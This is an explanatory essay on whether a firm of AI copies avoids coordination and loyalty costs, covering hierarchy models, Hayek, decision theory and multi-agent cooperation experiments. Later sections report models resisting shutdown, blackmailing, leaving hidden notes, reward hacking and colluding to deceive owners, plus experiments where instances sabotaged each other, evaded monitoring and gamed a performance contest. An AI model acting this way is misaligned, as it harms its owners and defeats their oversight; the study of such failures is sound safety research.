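In Radner's fastest arrangement, 32 managers find the best of 1,024 proposals in 32 + 5 = 37 steps. Each manager, including the top one, starts with 32 raw proposals and takes 32 steps to find the best of them. Then 16 managers hand their winners to the other 16, who each make one comparison. The number of managers making comparisons halves each round, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so there are five rounds. In a more ordinary firm, where a boss waits for results from 32 clerks, the same job takes 64 steps because the boss has to read the 32 winners one after another.

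In Schulte and Grüner's model, each manager has a fixed probability of picking the worse of two proposals. They find that Radner's arrangement is more likely to end up with the best proposal than either of the two more regular hierarchies they compare it with, so the firm doesn't have to give up accuracy for speed. Their formulas treat mistakes as independent of one another, an assumption that is doubtful for copies of one model.

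Adding managers soon stops helping. Reducing 1,024 proposals to one takes 12 steps with 256 managers, 11 with 512, and still 11 with 1,024. Van Zandt (1994) explains in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* that it would take ten even if communication were free and instant. Each comparison turns two proposals into one, so a step can at best halve the number that remain, and 1,024 must be halved ten times to reach one. Copies of one model would also need at least ten steps, however many there were.

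This minimum delay grows slowly, however. A thousand proposals need at least 10 steps and a billion need 30, so a firm could grow a millionfold and only triple its minimum delay. Taken alone, the delay is a weak argument against enormous firms. The total work matters more, because finding the best of *N* proposals takes *N* − 1 comparisons however the firm divides them. Radner's result also applies only to jobs like adding or finding a maximum, where the firm can combine the pieces in any grouping and get the same answer. Much of management doesn't work this way, because summaries can lose information. If one summary leaves out a delivery date and another leaves out the reason the date matters, no later step can recover what the firm needed to know.

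Delay makes decisions worse because conditions change while the firm is calculating. In Van Zandt's example, a firm divides a resource among its shops in every period, and each shop's needs drift over time. If head office does the whole calculation for 1,024 shops, it works from data 14 periods old. If it creates 32 divisions of 32 shops, each division can divide its own share using data only nine periods old. Head office decides only how much each division gets, using data 18 periods old. The total number of calculations rises by about 4%, from 3,073 to 3,201. Motives play no part in this decentralisation, and Van Zandt assumes that communication is free.

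Van Zandt describes a model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom, close to Dai's argument, in which two firms can always gain by merging. One becomes a subsidiary of the other. The parent's managers learn nothing about the subsidiary and transfer resources to or from it only when the parent's own costs make that worthwhile, so management costs stay the same and total expected costs fall. But the model has a best firm size if every branch of the hierarchy must have the same shape and managers can look only at individual shops, without summaries of whole divisions. A head office that can look at only a few shops can't divide resources sensibly among large divisions.

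In Van Zandt's model, a firm whose managers cost nothing has no maximum size, although head office's decisions are worth less and less as the firm grows. If managers cost anything at all, the firm has a best size. According to *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, head office's decisions in a large enough firm are worth less than the cost of running head office. Copies also cost something to run, so a firm made of them would have a best size too, though it might be very large.

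The same paper finds that faster managers make the best hierarchy larger and less decentralised, and a faster-changing environment makes it smaller and more decentralised. AI would probably speed up both the managers and the changes in their environment. If a firm's copies think a hundred times faster than people, the firm can keep track of far more shops, as long as the shops' needs change at the old speed. But if its customers and rivals also run on AI, prices and orders may change a hundred times faster too, and much of the gain would disappear.

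### Asking someone who knows

Even a well-informed worker sometimes meets a problem that only someone else can solve. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) argues that this is enough to explain why firms have layers. Because finding the right person for each problem is difficult, the firm teaches its ordinary workers to handle the common or easy problems, and they pass the rest up to specialists.

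The specialist's time is scarce. Suppose each worker in a repair firm gets 100 faults a week and can't fix ten of them, and the specialist needs half an hour to hear about a fault and answer. In a 40-hour week she can take 80 questions, so she can support eight workers. If the firm trains the workers to fix 95 faults each, she can support 16, but the firm has to pay for the extra training for all 16. Even if everyone is perfectly loyal, the firm still needs a hierarchy, and it chooses the amount of training that balances the cost of training against the cost of the specialist's time.

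Copying removes much of the reason for a hierarchy that exists because some people know more of the trade than others. The firm trains the specialist once and puts a copy at every desk, so nobody has to refer a fault to anyone else, and the hierarchy should become much flatter.

It could come back for a different reason. If the best model is expensive to run, the firm may give routine faults to a smaller, cheaper model and hard ones to the large model. This trade-off is much like Garicano's, with computing time in place of the specialist's time. But the small model, like Patel's distilled specialists, is not a copy of the large one.

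Some expertise also comes from the job itself. An instance that spent yesterday working on one customer's pump knows things about it that are not in the weights. An operator can duplicate that instance's context too, so that ten duplicates answer ten questions about the pump at once. But if a fault involves both the pump and its control software, and a different instance knows the software, duplicating either instance does not produce one that knows both. Somebody has to explain the pump to the software specialist, or the software to the pump specialist.

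### How hard it is to plan for separate observers

The shop problem has a neat solution because each copy acts once. When a team acts over many steps, finding the best rules can be the main difficulty. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied a problem in which two or more agents have a common payoff, each sees only its own observations, and someone must find the best plan for all of them over a limited number of steps. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete.

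NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, meaning the work may double with each small addition to the problem. A NEXP-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. So no method can solve every case of such a problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and in the worst cases the best known methods are even slower than exponential.

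In a small example, two agents with a shared goal each see a red or green light and then press one of two buttons, ten times over. A full plan for one agent has to name a button for every sequence of lights it might have seen so far. There are 2,046 such sequences, so each agent has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible plans, a number with more than 600 digits. The planner can't find the best plan for each agent separately, because the value of one agent's plan depends on the other's. If the agents could share every observation instantly and for free, they could act as a single agent, and the planning problem would fall into a class that computer scientists believe is easier. The agents have no conflict of interest, so the difficulty comes from their separate observations.

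This theorem is only weak evidence against Dai's huge firm. A worst-case result guarantees only that some cases are very hard, and the firm's actual problems may not be among them. A bakery in one city and a shipyard in another barely affect each other, so the firm can plan them almost separately. It also doesn't need the best possible plan, only one that is better than its rivals' plans. A thousand loyal people with separate observations would find the best plan just as hard to compute, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a firm of copies would stop growing at the size where human firms do. It does rule out the idea that a shared goal makes coordination easy in general.

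### Knowledge on the spot

An economist made a similar case against central planning long before anyone could prove such a theorem. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued in the 1930s and 1940s that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Their planned economy resembles Dai's firm in one respect. *Incentives in Teams*, a later economics paper, describes team theory as especially suited to large organisations, including planned economies with the kind of officials Lange and Lerner had in mind.

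Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board would never have the information. Much of what matters for economic decisions is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which lorries are about to travel half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which surplus stock could cover a shortage elsewhere. Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and much of it is out of date by the time it reaches the board. Hayek therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide, guided by prices. When tin becomes scarce, its users can respond to the higher price without knowing what caused it.

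The argument holds even if no one is selfish. If every shopkeeper were a copy of the planner, the planner would still learn about the half-empty lorry only if the copy on the spot noticed it, thought it worth reporting and got the message through in time.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI weakens both halves of Hayek's argument, that local knowledge is hard to move and that it is hard to use all in one place. Computers can now read old paper records. By learning from recordings of experienced workers, models can pick up skills those workers could never explain. Models also find patterns that no person on the spot would have noticed. Hayek's shopkeeper may have known which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's head office can now work this out from its sales data.

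Their formal model has a headquarters and two local managers, for instance in a café chain. Each of them first puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then bargain over the revenue, and each gets a share based on what it adds to the various groups it could join. Anyone who owns a café or its ovens has something to fall back on if the bargaining fails, so owners have more reason to make the effort. Two numbers decide who should own the cafés. One is λ, the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort. The other is α, the fraction of that value, without the coordination, that the manager could get alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if

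λ > 1 + 3α.

Coordination has to multiply the value by more than 2.5 if a manager could get half of it alone, but any gain from coordination is enough if she could get none of it alone.

When the local knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the model gives the opposite answer, and the managers should own the cafés. Once AI has turned that knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the first condition applies again. For *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of the cafés at a time, the condition becomes

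λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at one half, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as valuable if headquarters can handle ten cafés, and about 1.5 times as valuable if it can handle all 100.

This model describes separate owners who bargain, not a team, so it can show only a limited amount about copies. In the model, local ownership is better because it gives managers a reason to work harder. Copies with a shared goal would presumably learn the neighbourhood's tastes whoever owned the ovens, so local ownership would lose that advantage even if the knowledge stayed where it was. Hayek's problem would remain, because moving what the manager knows would still take time and work. The model leaves this out and treats the problem as a question of effort. Team theory and Van Zandt's work on delays come closer to what Hayek had in mind.

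Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence from human firms with ordinary computers. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system from headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked every store to its head office by satellite from 1987, and staff there decided what each store would stock. In American retailing, the four largest firms' share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but many other things changed over those decades, so the figure can't show how much of the rise was due to information technology. The two company cases are stronger evidence, because cheaper communication clearly moved decisions to the centre while the staff remained as self-interested as before. The cost of information was therefore part of what had kept those decisions in the shops.

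Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might stay partly decentralised. A signal takes minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to steer itself, and on a trading floor even milliseconds can matter. Models also handle rare situations worse than common ones, and local knowledge is often about rare situations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

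They mention in passing that the machines themselves may multiply the situations a plan has to cover, a difficulty that could be larger for a firm of copies. In their condition for central control, headquarters' capacity (*K*) matters only relative to the number of units below it (*N*). AI raises *K*, but a firm that can hire by copying a file will also raise *N*, and every new instance starts collecting its own local facts as soon as it begins work. If a firm goes from 1,000 copies to a million and headquarters can handle a thousand times as much, *N*/*K* does not change.

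## The case that identical weights do not give identical goals

Team theory assumes that all members have the same goal. Dai's firm would achieve this by copying one loyal worker, but copying a model's weights copies only how it responds to text. An instance's goals also depend on the text in its context.

Suppose a company sells access to a model that does whatever its user asks. One customer tells an instance to buy a used lorry as cheaply as possible, and the lorry's owner tells another instance to sell it for as much as possible. Both instances have the same weights and the same disposition to serve their users, but their goals conflict. Two identical thermostats in one room would conflict in the same way if someone set one to heat the room to 22 degrees and the other to cool it to 18.

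An instance's aims depend on its weights, its instructions and the rest of its context, such as the documents it has read. An operator could make all three identical, but then every copy would do the same piece of work, which is rarely what a firm needs. The user also doesn't control all the instructions. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that developers add a system prompt to the user's request, and that users generally can't see it.

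Copies can end up with different goals because each copy's goals refer to itself, because they take instructions from different people, or because separate experience or training has changed them.

### Goals that refer to their holder

When instances share a goal such as "the firm makes a profit", the same outcome satisfies all of them. An indexical goal contains a word like "I" or "my", so it refers to something different for each instance. If two copies both want "my task to finish first", their goals are worded identically, but at most one of them can succeed.

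Shulman's selfish emulation cares about both of her copies, B and C, because both are her future selves. Under the same rule, each copy cares only about its own future selves, so the original would want to train B and C to care about one another.

A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs* makes the point more generally. Emulations who all believe that the individual comes first share a value, but sharing it doesn't help them act as a unit. For that, they would need to put the group's needs, as expressed through a chain of command, above their own lives. If most of them did, it would hardly matter how much their other values differed.

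AI systems may not have goals of this kind. Sotala traces human self-interest to evolution, which favoured organisms that survived long enough to breed. He adds that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, since an agent has to exist to work towards it. This reason is weak for copies with a shared goal, because another copy can carry on the work. But a copy whose goal is "my task succeeds" has more reason to keep itself running.

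Training could produce such a goal by accident. Suppose a developer trains a coding model one instance at a time and rewards it whenever its program passes the tests. Because there is only one program, the goals "the program passes" and "my program passes" lead to the same reward, so training favours neither. The difference may not show until two copies need the same test server.

The developer could instead train many copies together and reward them for the team's result, but it is hard to tell which copy deserves the credit. *AGIs as collectives* describes how one member's clumsy first attempts at a new skill may get in the others' way. This lowers the team's reward, so the learner gives up a skill that would eventually have helped everyone. Ngo thinks the problem would be worst if developers had trained one agent alone and then copied it, since methods for training groups might have lagged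 behind.

### Instructions from different people

The two instances negotiating over the lorry disagree because they work for different principals. Their disagreement can cost both principals money even if each instance is perfectly loyal. Suppose the lorry is worth £30,000 to the buyer and £20,000 to the seller, so a sale would create a gain of £10,000. Each principal has heard that stubborn negotiators do better, and tells their instance to refuse any deal that gives them less than £7,000 of the gain. The seller's instance will accept no less than £27,000 and the buyer's will pay no more than £23,000, so there is no sale.

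Hadfield and Koh describe this as a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. People have long gained from sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, but a human negotiator can be only so stubborn. In theory an owner could give an AI agent any preferences, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

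An economy that ran on copies of one model would therefore keep many of its bargaining costs if the copies had many owners. Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) discusses a more alarming version of this from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. Critch argues that a society in which many AI systems act for many people could go badly wrong even if every system serves its own user faithfully. His example is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which he attributes to competing traders' algorithms. Ngo thinks nobody has yet given a compelling account of how faithful systems would cause a catastrophe this way.

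Dai's firm has one owner, so it avoids bargaining between owners. But its copies still need different jobs. One might have instructions to cut the firm's computing bill by a fifth, and another to halve the time customers wait for a reply, which takes more servers. If the copies treat their instructions as final goals, they will quarrel like two departments. If they instead treat them as evidence of what the owner wants, they can compare what they know and work out which matters more to the firm. Dai's argument depends on copies treating their instructions as evidence, which the developer has to train them to do.

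### Drift

Copies that start with the same goal may not keep it. An instance that has worked with one supplier for a month may start to put that supplier's convenience ahead of the firm's. If the change comes only from its context, the operator can discard the context and start again. If the firm has trained the instance further for its particular job, the change is in the weights, and the instance is no longer an exact copy.

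Shulman and Hanson disagree about how hard it would be to keep copies' values from diverging. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson says Shulman seems to think of a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system can store easily. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate values from the rest of a large mind so neatly. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He also notes that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones.

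An experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite gives Hanson some support. Researchers trained a language model on the narrow task of writing code with security holes, and its advice on an unrelated subject changed too. It suggested that a user having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin, which the original model did not do. The training data were deliberately bad, though, and ordinary training in tax law or pump repair might have much smaller side effects.

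The comparison with nations and species is weaker evidence, because nobody can restore a nation to an earlier state, whereas the firm Shulman describes resets its copies before they have time to change. But anything a copy has written down survives the reset. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude expected a memory wipe and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances. A firm can't prevent this by banning all notes if it wants its copies to leave each other useful ones.

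### A population, or one system?

Ngo treats a group of copies as a population and expects it to behave differently from a single system of the same ability. The developer of a single modular AGI trains all its modules together on one objective. In the collective described in *AGIs as collectives*, each member has its own training signal and cooperates when that suits its own incentives. Each member is also intelligent enough to fill any role and may have large ambitions of its own.

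Ngo expects such a collective to pursue goals less consistently than the equivalent single system, because its members' goals may conflict. He is not confident of this, because competition between members could also make the whole group more dangerous, as competition between companies makes humanity more dangerous to chimpanzees. He also thinks that modules trained together would cooperate more efficiently. He suggests that a person with a brain twice the usual size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But a collective can reorganise itself when its structure stops working.

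Another argument starts from human teams. If AI systems gain power by working in groups, as people do, a reasonable first guess is that their groups will have the same problems, including management overhead, defection and even mutiny. The analogy is good for management overhead, which arises whenever members know different things, but much weaker for mutiny. Mutineers want something their commander doesn't, and human crews, unlike copies of one model, don't all start from one tested original.

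Hadfield and Koh start from the opposite guess, that the obstacles to very large firms are peculiar to humans. They observe that most people dislike work, while designers could in principle give AI agents rewards that prevent shirking, so nobody would need to monitor them. But dislike of work is only one source of agency costs. The salesman who gives away discounts to win his bonus may be the hardest worker in the firm, but his bonus rewards the wrong thing. An AI agent's training can also reward the wrong thing.

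A comment under *AGIs as collectives* offers two tests for whether a set of computers holds one AI system or several. The first is whether the parts have different final goals, so that one part might, for example, act at random to stop another from predicting it. The second is whether both halves would keep pursuing goals if someone cut every cable between them. Copies with a shared goal are one system by the first test but several by the second. Dai's argument depends on the first test, but information costs arise because the copies have to communicate over cables.

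### What counts as "me"

Whether the goal "my task succeeds" causes conflict between copies depends on what "my" refers to. For a person this is clear, because each person has one body and one memory. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Pando Problem* that for a language model there are several reasonable answers. Pando is a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from a single root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, so each trunk is in some ways a separate tree, but the grove is in other ways a single organism.

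A model's "self" might be one conversation, all the conversations that run on the same weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and manner through successive updates. It might also be a character, meaning a stable personality that training has produced. The same weights can support more than one character, so the weights behind the helpful Claude could also support a sneaky one, whom Kulveit calls Fraud. A developer could probably recreate a character fairly well by training a different model on enough examples of it.

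Agency costs depend heavily on what "I" refers to. If it means this conversation, two copies that both want "my task" to succeed are rivals. If it means the weights, their indexical goal works like a shared one. If it means the character, Claude and Fraud could be opponents even when they run on the same weights, while two different models that play the same character could be allies. Kulveit thinks that people who imagine a human-like self expect AI systems to be more consistent than they are, and overlook how systems that resemble each other might cooperate without any plan.

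Courts may face a practical form of the problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that before anyone can be held responsible for harm an AI agent has caused, someone has to establish which AI did it. That is difficult when AI systems can copy, split and merge, and when a "single" agent is often already a set of instances running on several models. A firm's owner would have the same difficulty deciding which copies to correct.

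### Cooperation between copies whose choices match

Even copies with rival goals may have a reason to cooperate. Some decision theorists argue for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a sufficiently similar opponent, because this makes it more likely that the opponent will cooperate too. According to Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Douglas Hofstadter named this idea superrationality.

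Two instances of a coding model might share a server and care only about their own tasks. Each can use a fair share of the memory or take as much as it can. If both share, each instance earns 3 points for its task. If both grab, each earns 1. If one grabs while the other shares, the one that grabs earns 5 and the other gets nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that the other instance makes the same choice as this one, whichever choice this one makes. Sharing then earns 3*p* on average, and grabbing earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Sharing is better if

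3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, that is, if *p* > 5/7.

An instance should share if it is more than about 71% sure of a match. At 90%, sharing yields an expected 2.7 points and grabbing yields 1.4.

This reasoning treats an instance's own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an instance considers only what its choice causes. The two instances decide separately, so neither can affect the chance, *q*, that the other will share. Sharing earns 3*q* and grabbing earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q* more. Two instances that reason causally therefore both grab and earn 1 point each, even if they are perfect copies and know it.

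Evidential reasoning requires that instances with identical weights also know they are dealing with copies, and that their contexts be similar enough for one instance's choice to be evidence of the other's. A high rate of matching choices in past games doesn't establish that the choices are evidence of each other. If instances share only 10% of the time, independently of one another, their choices match in 82% of games, well above 5/7. They match this often because nearly all instances grab, and an instance that decides to share still has only a 10% chance that the other will too.

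Randomness also weakens the link. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so even two instances with the same prompt can choose differently. Suppose an instance doesn't know its model's habits, and thinks the model is equally likely to share 95% of the time or 5% of the time. Its own decision to share is strong evidence for the 95% rate, and the chance that the other instance makes the same choice is about 90%. If the possible rates are 80% and 20%, that chance is only 68%, and the instance should grab.

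Matching choices also help only when both copies should do the same thing. If the server can run only one job at a time, two copies that both wait do no better than two that both try to run their jobs at once. The buyer and seller of the lorry have different options, so it is unclear what a matching choice would be.

Copies with a shared goal can cooperate without relying on matching choices. If each instance wants the highest total, the outcomes are worth 6 when both share, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. Sharing is then better whatever the other instance does, so a causal reasoner will share too. Matching choices can also produce cooperation among copies that don't have a shared goal.

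Copies could also cooperate by verifying each other. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz about agents that can read each other's programs. An agent can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". If both agents follow it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program, even in a game they play only once. For language models, the "program" would have to include the instructions as well as the weights. Otherwise someone could secretly instruct a genuine copy to defect.

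Training that scores each instance separately may undermine cooperation between copies. In one common method, a model attempts the same problem many times and is then made more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored above average. Suppose it attempts the server problem 16 times, and each attempt is scored by its average result against the other 15. If eight attempts share and eight grab, the sharers score 1.4 and the grabbers about 3.1. Grabbing scores higher however many attempts share, so training pushes the model towards grabbing until every attempt earns 1 point, although all could have earned 3. If the score were instead the two instances' combined points, sharing would average about 5.5 and grabbing 3.6, and the same method would train the model to share. Scoring each instance separately would produce conflict here whether it changed the model's goals, its reasoning or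 only its habits.

### Agreement with each other and loyalty to the owner

If every copy is loyal to one owner, the copies also agree with each other, except when they differ over facts. But copies that agree with each other aren't necessarily loyal, because they can all share a goal that their owner doesn't have. Patel fears this could happen to the shareholders of an automated firm.

Hadfield and Koh explain how this could happen by comparing training an AI system to writing a contract. No employment contract covers every situation, so it always omits some of what the employer wants. Developers have the same difficulty when they specify a reward. Hadfield and Koh therefore write that even if AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

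Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and trains its support model by rewarding it for each complaint it closes that the customer doesn't reopen within a week. The model may learn to give plausible wrong answers that take ten days to fail. If the firm runs 1,000 copies, they may cooperate perfectly, sharing the wrong answers that earn the most reward and never competing for credit. An auditor looking for conflict among the copies would find none, but the firm would still lose its customers.

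The comparison with contracts is imperfect. An employee arrives with interests of her own, such as a wish to leave early, and a gap in her contract gives her room to pursue them. A model may have had no such interest before training, but training can make exploiting a gap in the reward its goal. Also, some people exploit a bad contract, some do the job properly anyway, and some complain to the boss, whereas copies of one model are more likely to respond alike.

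Hadfield and Koh discuss a related problem with AI agents that shop on people's behalf. If no buyer is large and the agents make independent mistakes that average out to zero, the mistakes don't affect market prices, but if the agents all err in the same direction, prices no longer reflect what people want. A firm of copies has this problem internally, because all the copies probably share any flaw in one copy's goal.

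The owner does have one advantage in being able to retrain the model once and replace every copy, whereas an ordinary employer cannot correct the motives of 1,000 people overnight. But the owner first has to notice the flaw, and the copies have to allow the change. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

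Agreement among disloyal copies would also make the flaw harder to find. In an ordinary firm, colleagues might report a dishonest manager. Bostrom counts the lack of disgruntled employees who might leak secrets as an advantage of a unified AI system, but a leak would help an owner whom the system is deceiving. Many safety proposals rely on setting AI systems against each other, and *The Pando Problem* uses a small experiment to show why this might fail. Kulveit invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the right hand fence against the left. A real fight is almost impossible because each hand "knows" too much about the other's plans, though staging one is easy.

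The reasoning that lets rival copies share a server could also help copies deceive their owner. A support instance might consider telling the owner about the wrong answers. If it treats its choice as evidence of what the others will do, it may conclude that they will stay silent if it does, and that the scheme is safe.

For the same reason, testing one copy shows only part of the risk. In the comments under *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo points out that someone might be confident one AI system isn't working against them without being confident about 1,000 copies of it working together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson likewise concludes from recent cases that a group of individually safe agents is often not safe.

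An owner who isn't sure of the copies' loyalty might therefore deliberately give them conflicting incentives, for instance by rewarding some copies for every false report they find in the others' work. The firm would then have to pay for auditors again, and some of the conflicts of interest that Dai expected copying to remove would return.

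## Experiments on whether instances of one model keep to a common goal

Whether a firm of copies needs auditors depends partly on how the copies behave when their owner gives them all the same goal. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* under conditions that should have made cooperation easy. The instances could send each other unlimited messages and lost nothing by helping one another.

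### Ten copies with free messages

In each run, ten instances of one model act as the staff of an imaginary company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, and each instance starts with pieces that no other instance has. Each instance always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces, such as the budgets of four departments. An instance uses a public directory to find who holds the pieces it needs, then asks for them. An instance that sends a piece also keeps it. Once an instance has all four pieces for a task, it submits the task and earns $10,000.

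All ten instances have the same instruction, to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others. But a board they can all see lists the revenue from each task under the name of the instance that submitted it. Sending a piece therefore raises the total but not the sender's figure. An instance that maximises the total should answer every request, while one that maximises only its own figure has no reason to answer or refuse.

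To estimate the most tasks the workers could finish, Yadav and colleagues ran a simple program that requests every piece it needs, answers every request and submits immediately. Each task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten workers with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in ten of these two-round cycles. The program averaged 204, slightly more because pieces spread during a run and some workers already have the ones a new task needs.

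They then ran eight language models five times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the ceiling, completing 161 tasks on average, or 79%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, while the company's more capable o3 reached only 17%. General ability and tasks completed were almost uncorrelated across the eight models (*r* = 0.16), though eight are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### Unwilling or incompetent?

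A group can fail because its members don't answer requests, or because they are bad at asking for what they need and submitting finished work. To tell these causes apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requests every missing piece from everyone who holds it, and the instances decide whether to answer. In the other, software truthfully answers every request, and the instances only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. If a group does badly in the first version and well in the second, the problem is that its members don't answer requests.

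| Model | No automation | Only requests automated | Only answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Groups of o3 instances reached 15% of the 204-task ceiling when software made the requests and 95% when software answered them, so they could clearly ask and submit but were poor at answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash instances answered requests well but were poor at making them.

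The method doesn't completely separate incompetence from unwillingness. Groups of o3-mini reached 50% on their own but only 17% when software made the requests for them, and GPT-5-mini also did worse. Automating requests that the instances had made imperfectly should not have lowered their output, so it must have changed something else. The software asks every holder again in every round, and perhaps the instances handled so many messages badly. If so, part of the shortfall came from incompetence at answering rather than unwillingness.

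The instances also wrote private notes before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 instance called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

This is the best evidence that copies given the same instruction may still bargain with each other, but it has weaknesses. The search counted the word "leverage" in any sense, and it found almost nothing in the notes of o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also class as uncooperative. Another o3 instance planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need", even though a sender keeps whatever it sends. That instance seems to have misunderstood the rules, and a clearer explanation might have been enough to make it share.

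### Protocols, bonuses and a larger group

Yadav and colleagues told the instances the best policy, which was to ask for everything they needed, send what others asked for, and submit as soon as they could. This raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157 and o3's from 34 to 63, although the instances' rewards hadn't changed. Many instances had apparently been willing to follow orders but hadn't worked out that maximising revenue meant answering requests.

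Yadav and colleagues also tried paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. Output rose from 34 tasks to 100 for o3 and from 79 to 137 for GPT-5-mini, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that o3's instances had lacked a private reason to help. In a human firm such a bonus would be an agency cost, since it pays people to do what a loyal employee does anyway. But the bonus comes on top of the revenue from tasks, so even a perfectly loyal instance might respond to it, counting it towards the total it is supposed to maximise.

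Hiding the other instances' revenues, the public messages and each instance's own earlier notes raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%, but those runs varied so much that the drop may be due to chance. Because all three were hidden at once, the experiment can't show whether seeing one another's revenues had made the instances competitive.

With 20 instances the ceiling rises to 400 tasks. Most models completed a smaller share of the ceiling with 20 instances than with ten, but the drop was usually small. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%, while o3 stayed about the same, at 17% and 18%. DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks with 20 instances than with ten. Yadav and colleagues describe a much steeper drop in efficiency, but they compare two different measures. Their figures for ten instances are the share of ready tasks that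 the instances submitted, and those for 20 are total tasks divided by 400.

All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a related test on newer models. Four instances of one Claude model discuss a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts they all have favour the wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are split among them. An instance that has all the facts nearly always chooses correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%.

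These instances had no obvious reason to hide anything. They more probably failed to see which of their facts mattered, or didn't believe the one instance that had the decisive fact. Groups of people make the same mistake. More capable models did better in this test, so the absence of that pattern among the 2025 models may not hold for newer models or other tasks. The test still suggests that copies can share a goal but fail to use much of what they know.

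### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also gave three instances of one model jobs that could not all succeed. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and the program ran on a machine they could all access. At first, the instances had no information about each other. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

The Rust instance might install its version and find ten minutes later that a TypeScript version had replaced it. Instances of every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, though a colleague with different orders could also have explained the change. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and installed harmful code disguised as another instance's work. One instance of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify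 itself as TypeScript so that its rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

The models differed greatly in how the fights ended. With Mythos 5, all three instances agreed to a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one instance locking the others out, or without any settlement. In many of the truces, the instances apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. More capable models weren't always gentler. Some instances of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 locked the others out before making peace.

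In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest between the languages. The Rust instance looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to "be careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two instances lost and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

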